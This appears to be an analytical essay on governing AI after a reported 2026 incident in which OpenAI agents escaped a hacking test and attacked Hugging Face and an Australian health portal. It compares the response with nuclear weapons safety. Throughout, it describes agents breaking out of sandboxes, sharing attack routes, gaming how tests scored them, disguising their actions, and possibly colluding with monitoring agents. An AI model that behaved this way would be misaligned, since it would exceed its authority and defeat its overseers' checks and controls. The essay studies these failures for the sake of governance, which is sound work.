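OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then emailed a public inbox meant for cybersecurity tips, where staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the choice of inbox. OpenAI told officials it needed the time for "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

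The government and the company agreed that the agent had accessed some nonpublic files and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records. They had not settled whether anyone broke the law, and Australia set up a taskforce to consider the question. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reported that three other government bodies might also have been affected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

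OpenAI's openness was also in question after agents took over a German wiki, an incident the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully answer a claim about executives. The company also argued, correctly, that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, but a company doesn't need one to tell a website's owner that its agents have attacked the site.

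### Pauses and a shelved model

On July 25 OpenAI stopped training and running the research model that had led the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

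In September OpenAI paused again, saying it would halt other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. Press Trust of India traced the decision to September 20, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press connected the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

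These pauses delayed OpenAI's work while its competitors continued theirs, so they were more than symbolic. But OpenAI could decide without outside approval what to stop and when to restart, and it said it would resume training when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards.

### Evaluators on the inside

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

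The METR team arrived more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and embedded evaluators could see problems earlier. Their value would depend on whether they could choose what to examine, publish without the company's approval and stop a dangerous test. METR has also called for companies to log misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers in charge. The investigators would try to establish what motivated the misbehavior and how training produced it, according to The Decoder.

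Evaluators also need something definite to evaluate, such as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. For a hacking test, a developer might argue that agents cannot reach the internet and that staff will stop any run in which an agent tries. By June 27 OpenAI had evidence against both claims. If the company had needed an approved safety case to continue the tests, it would have had to explain why they should go on.

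Safety cases can also become a formality. A British inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the people preparing its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. An AI company under pressure to resume training could make the same mistake, particularly if it both wrote and judged its own safety case.

### The case against slowing down

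Trump has argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead in AI. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can hold back a model without a common rule, but others may not do the same, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Amodei proposed coordination to reduce that pressure. But a coordinated slowdown might also protect the companies that are already ahead, and it would not bind Chinese developers unless their government agreed.

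### What binds the companies

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

| Measure | Legal force | Who checks |
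|---|---|---|
| Companies' own pauses | None | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | None; a public promise | Evaluators, on terms the company accepts |
| White House accord | None | An outside auditor |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding on large developers | State officials |
| European Union's AI Act | Binding on companies that offer the most capable models in the EU | The European Commission |

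OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company plans to comply with the Californian and European laws. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the risk is that they evade oversight. Its coverage of the attack on Hugging Face is less clear because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, as OpenAI's agents arguably tried to do, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A company that lost control of hundreds of agents could therefore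 plausibly argue that it did not have to report the incident.

Australia had no dedicated AI safety law when the agent entered the Medicare portal. The government is now expected to introduce one in 2027.

### Washington and Beijing

Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited the White House on September 24, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump had said that morning he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and had claimed that China agreed.

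The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official descriptions of the channel, which use nearly the same words and do not define an incident.

The channel could be useful if agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, because the victim might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. A government also cannot explain an incident it does not know about, and for a week after the intrusion into Hugging Face, even OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible.

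Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, which goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi called for the two countries to cooperate in keeping AI under human control. The official Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Washington had not yet published its own summary.

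Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super." In September, he had expected no such step. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that officials had not announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

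## Can the nuclear record guide the control of advanced AI?

Trump and Xi have not yet said what their "joint guardrails" on AI will contain. People who propose such rules often look to nuclear weapons for a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, sorts them by the problem they address: how societies first respond to a powerful new technology, how rival states compete over it, what international institutions could do, and how governments should regulate safety at home.

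As she describes them, few of these works deal with how governments kept their own bombs from going off. The studies of domestic safety draw mostly on nuclear power plants and other regulated industries, and much of the rest concerns arms races, treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What the comparison is for

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ. It gives writers a vocabulary for rivalry between states. One group, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters countries from seeking dominance through AI. Nuclear history also offers warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb project. He concluded that developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful AI, because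 rivals would be close behind and leave them little time for it.

The comparison also makes drastic proposals easier to discuss, since the United States once proposed handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body. That proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, is central to *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues. Hatz summarizes the study as finding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because both superpowers were by then vulnerable and wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would be.

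Other writers reject the comparison or narrow it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI increases gradually. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that rules like those for genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but very risky. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but spreads so much faster that treaties may be too slow.

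These objections are strong against copying a treaty but apply less to a coded lock or a safety switch, which does the same job whether a country has one bomb or a thousand. Hatz's defense doesn't settle whether such remedies would work on AI either, because a comparison can supply good vocabulary and warnings without showing that a particular remedy would transfer. Judging that requires knowing why the remedy worked on bombs.

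### Locks for chips and models

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues took the permissive action link as a precedent for controlling the training of dangerous models. Training an advanced model requires a very large number of specialized chips. Under their proposal, the chips would start a risky training run only after several parties approved it with digital signatures. They called the idea speculative and thought only extreme circumstances might justify it.

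Other proposals would put the lock elsewhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which chips encrypt a model during training and nobody can release it without an overseer's key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that let a chip do a fixed amount of computing, after which it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an extra processor that could enforce rules, such as allowing a model to run only with particular safeguards.

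| Proposal | What stays locked | Who can unlock it | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several parties | The chips for a large training run | All the parties together | Harm from a model they all approved |
| Model locking | The finished model, outside authorized chips | An overseer | Harmful use inside the laboratory that trained it |
| Licensed chips | Computing beyond a set amount | The license provider | Harm done within the license |
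| Rule-enforcing chips | Any use that breaks the rules | Whoever sets the rules | Harm the rules did not foresee |

In 2025 engineers still had to develop much of this hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that they would have to do so without making the chips too expensive, less efficient or less secure. The paper also discusses approval by several parties.

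A lock suits a nuclear weapon because the weapon stays locked for almost its whole life. Jerome Wiesner's locks could no longer restrain a military unit once it had received the code. A company earns money from an AI model only while the model is running, and a model in daily use is always unlocked in this sense.

Locks on AI also have to stop different things from locks on nuclear weapons. A permissive action link stops a person who has the weapon but not the code. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI had authorized, and the company never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Model locking and a valid license would both have allowed the test. Rule-enforcing chips would have helped only if someone had written the right rule beforehand.

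Locks on models would be more useful against theft. An encrypted copy is useless to a thief without the key, much as a locked bomb is. But if someone obtains an unencrypted copy, getting it back doesn't restore secrecy, because the thief can make more copies. A stolen warhead can't be duplicated this way, and a self-disabling lock can ruin it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the Trump administration to require an off-switch for all advanced AI (Van Beek, 2025, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*). An off-switch is simpler than a coded lock, but the system keeps running until someone uses it, whereas a locked weapon stays safe until someone unlocks it. The person at the switch has to recognize the danger in time, which OpenAI's staff failed to do after the alert of June 27.

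A closer equivalent to a bomb's lock would block particular actions while the rest of the system keeps working. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system handles classified documents and some lines lack the usual secrecy markings. The system might label those lines unclassified or reveal their contents in a summary. Its operators could forbid both actions and have a person review the unmarked lines, and the system could still take the correct action. This is a small-scale version of the always/never problem, and here the operators can satisfy both requirements.

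*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) likewise recommends giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. It also warns that a very capable system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. The designers of nuclear weapon locks at Sandia did not face this problem, because a bomb cannot persuade anyone to enter the code.

### One in a million, a million times a day

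Carl Walske's numerical limits applied to a clearly defined event. A nuclear explosion was anything above the energy of four pounds of TNT, and engineers could state the risk for each weapon in each accident. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) presents nuclear regulators' use of quantitative risk limits as a possible lesson for AI. Hatz describes a proposal called affirmative safety, which would require a developer to show that certain risks were below a limit set in advance.

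AI developers have no equivalent of the four-pound limit on the nuclear yield of an accidental detonation. An agent may use the same commands to break into a practice server as it would to break into a hospital's. Whether they are harmful depends on who owns the computer and what the agent's operators have allowed, which an instrument can't measure as it can an explosion. A company could still set a limit for narrower events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that is supposed to be isolated.

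A one-in-a-million limit allows more failures when a system is in constant use. If a model carries out a million tasks a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a serious unauthorized act, there would be one such act a day on average. Walske applied the same figure to one or two weapon accidents a year. The public might accept more harmful acts by an AI system, since most would do far less damage than a nuclear explosion, but somebody would have to decide how many.

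Heavy use also gives developers evidence that weapon engineers could never collect. This model would complete three million tasks in three days, and if none failed, that would support an upper limit of about one failure per million tasks. But the limit would apply only to tasks like those counted, and only if the model acted the same way when the stakes were higher or when nobody seemed to be watching.

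### When the system can respond to the test

A bomb does not adapt to its tests. When Stan Spray's group burned circuit boards, the plastic charred as it would in a real crash, whatever the engineers hoped to find. A modest number of tests, together with known melting points, could therefore support a strong claim about safety.

In the July 2026 tests at OpenAI, by contrast, the outside investigators found that many agents were trying to work out how the software scored them, and that some disguised their actions. The agents evidently responded to being scored. A test may therefore measure how a model responds to being tested, which could make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The findings don't show that models generally behave better when they recognize a test, and these agents behaved very badly in one.

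Experimental results, whether reassuring or alarming, may not show how AI models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI found in an experiment that its models attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. That is useful evidence about those conditions, but it would be stronger if records of ordinary use showed the same drop. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite simulations in which AI models deceived their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes against orders, but a model may act differently in what looks like a war game.

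Behavior outside the laboratory is more convincing. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 alarmed its testers in cybersecurity tests that became public in July. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute called this the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

### Barriers that an agent can search

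Sandia's safety design did not require estimating how hot a fire would get, because the weak link would fail before the barrier did. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects similar strategies that don't depend on knowing probabilities and applies them to systems built on large language models. The strategies include parts designed to fail so that more important ones survive, systems that disable themselves, and sandboxes.

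Engineers could borrow the order of failure directly, for example by building a test network whose outside connection shuts off whenever its monitoring software stops. An agent that disabled the monitor would cut itself off. The shutoff would have to work through hardware the agent could not reach, just as the weak link's melting point does not depend on the wiring around it.

The design worked on bombs partly because a fire doesn't search for another way in, whereas OpenAI's agents could after the repairs of July 5. Agents can each try thousands of routes and, if they can communicate, tell one another which ones work, so they might get through an overlooked gap that many fires would not have exposed.

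Adding more barriers helps only if they don't share a weakness, a problem that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines. If a company trains its agents and the AI that monitors them in the same way, for example, a single flaw may affect both. Sandia paired strong links of different construction, and the company could similarly combine a monitoring model with a physical limit on the network.

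*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that safety should start with a system's design rather than with barriers around it. Early nuclear reactors had inherent weaknesses, and engineers added safety devices to contain them. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, researchers put much more effort into reactors that were safe by design. The paper similarly proposes that developers build values into a model throughout its training instead of correcting the finished product.

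Weapons support this argument less well than reactors do. Insensitive high explosive made the weapon itself less dangerous, but strong links were barriers around a device that could still destroy a city. Engineers could also test insensitive explosive by dropping or burning it, while developers have no comparably direct way to check a model's values. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for examining a model's internals are still too immature to give conclusive evidence. Until that changes, a developer who relied on good training alone would be much like the officials who assumed that a burning bomb would become a dud.

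### Standing down when nobody can see it

President Bush could take bombers off alert in 1991 because missiles and submarines still deterred an attack. The unloaded bombers kept most of their value, and crews could have reloaded them. An AI company can likewise reduce some risk by pausing training while it continues to sell its existing models. But an unfinished or unreleased new model earns nothing and may lose its advantage as competitors catch up.

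A government could also see whether its rival's bombers were on the runway. In the 1980s the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at an AI data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes forbidden from permitted computing. Verification is more promising if inspectors concentrate on hardware. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if governments track the chips and prepare the methods early.

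Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They give two reasons why even an honest promise may not reassure a rival for long. The penalty for breaking it may seem large today but small once AI has made the United States far stronger. Leaders also change, or change their minds, so proof of good intentions now is weak evidence of intentions later. Patell and Guest still think partial reassurance could reduce the danger of war, because rivals would not be sure that AI could give such an advantage or that the United States would abuse it.

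Neither difficulty mattered as much in 1991. Even if one side had broken its promises, it could not have destroyed the other's submarines, so cheating would have gained it little. If a lead in AI can grow quickly, a country that cheats on a pause might gain a great deal. The nuclear precedent is therefore much harder to apply to a long, general halt than to a short pause after an accident, which a company can justify by its own interest in avoiding another accident.

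### Who can overrule the owner

Independent assessment helped nuclear safety when the assessors had the engineers' evidence and could take it to someone with the power to act. Sandia had evidence in 1974 that the SRAM-A missile was unsafe, but the missile stayed on alert bombers until 1990, when Dick Cheney, who could give the Air Force orders, had it removed.

AI companies now have capable outside assessors, including METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. In this respect they may be better placed than the nuclear program, which had few experts outside its own laboratories. But the assessors depend on the companies for access, and nobody in the American government has the direct authority over a private company's models that Cheney had over nuclear weapons. Governments built nuclear weapons for themselves, whereas companies have led the development of AI and own the results.

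Several of the studies that Hatz reviewed therefore recommend an outside regulator with a clear mandate. In one version, private auditors would examine a company's management and security under public supervision, and a public body would test the models whose failure would be most dangerous. This could meet the nuclear condition if the public body could also stop a test or a release. Without that power, its staff might spend years giving briefings to persuade others to act, as Sandia's engineers did for sixteen years.

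### Safety advice that improves the product

The United States could describe the idea of coded warhead locks to the Soviet Union without making Soviet warheads more powerful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) shows why AI safety work is harder to share. Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave acceptably, but a government could use the same method to make it promote an ideology. A test of how well a model can hack could help train it to hack. Research on how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient models.

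The commentary also credits earlier contact between specialists with making cooperation on coded locks possible. That may overstate the role of those contacts, since John McNaughton shared the idea in a public speech. The episode is stronger evidence that a government can publish a safety principle than that such help works.

American officials refused to give Pakistan coded locks partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would increase the overall risk. The same could happen with AI. A Chinese commander might use a somewhat safer system for work he would never have given to the old one. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

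RAND prefers to begin cooperation with China on subjects that reveal little about the technology, such as risk management and incident reporting. It concedes that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most American techniques anyway, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter. As of January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, so the United States might learn from them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also considers verification methods and shared protocols suitable for cooperation.

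### The organizational reply

People who find these technical comparisons weak may still accept a comparison between organizations, since an air force and an AI company can both neglect a warning. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) examines organizational failings that contributed to past disasters and argues that AI developers have not learned from them. It distinguishes accidents from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident but have not yet done so. A habit among managers of overruling safety staff would be a hazard even in a year without an accident.

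The paper also criticizes the common picture of safeguards as slices of cheese with randomly placed holes, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up. It argues that an organization's structure determines where failures occur. The case of the missing warheads at Minot fits this explanation better than the cheese model, because one false belief undermined every check at once.

Three failings recur in the nuclear record. Engineers could not get good information about accidents. The people who understood the danger could not order anyone to act on it. The services that wanted the weapons led the groups that judged their safety. Each failing has a parallel in AI. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about an intrusion it had found. Tests continued despite what an internal team knew in May. Most companies judge their own safeguards.

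The parallel is weakest on secrecy. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face intrusion within about six weeks, while Stevens's history of weapon safety took more than twenty years to reach the public, and large parts were still missing. Private ownership helped disclosure, because the victim was another company and announced the attack itself, whereas a bomb that fell on an Air Force base usually had no independent witness.

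Companies still choose most of what they publish, so the most open company may look the most dangerous, just as the United States seems to have had more nuclear accidents than countries that admit to none. One study in Hatz's review proposes that developers decide in advance which events they must report. This would reduce the advantage of staying silent, provided the rule covered every company and included near misses. The new channel between Washington and Beijing has no public definition of an incident, so each government can decide what to mention.

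Competition makes the other two failings harder to correct. If a company gives its safety staff the power to stop a release, it may lose customers to a company that does not. The Air Force also cited competition, using the Soviet threat to defend armed flights and keeping old bombs. Yet much of what the engineers wanted, such as better firefighting and a change in how crews started engines, would barely have affected the balance with Moscow. An AI company can test its own claims about competition by asking how many days a particular safeguard would delay a release.

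### Two readings of the Hugging Face intrusion

In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had a series of warnings, treated each as a separate fault and resumed testing after repairs. Officials had responded in much the same way to a nuclear false alarm, which they blamed on a cheap chip. OpenAI paused the tests on July 5 for only two days. Under the Drell panel's rule on the burden of proof, it would have kept them stopped until someone outside the testing team was satisfied that agents could no longer get out.

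The intrusion also differed from a nuclear accident in which luck prevented a detonation, because no single event separated success from catastrophe. The agents did real but limited harm, and better isolation might have reduced that harm without eliminating it. The 1,200 agents exchanged methods, and about 700 joined the attack, so counting each one as an independent trial, like a bomb in a separate accident, would badly misstate the risk. If a company copied the two-man rule by assigning one agent to watch another, the two might both join an attack.

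The detonation reading would also put nearly all the effort into strengthening the sandbox. Fire and impact have no purpose, so Sandia's engineers only had to block or divert energy. OpenAI's agents had a motive to cheat, which the company could have reduced by correcting the impossible tasks.
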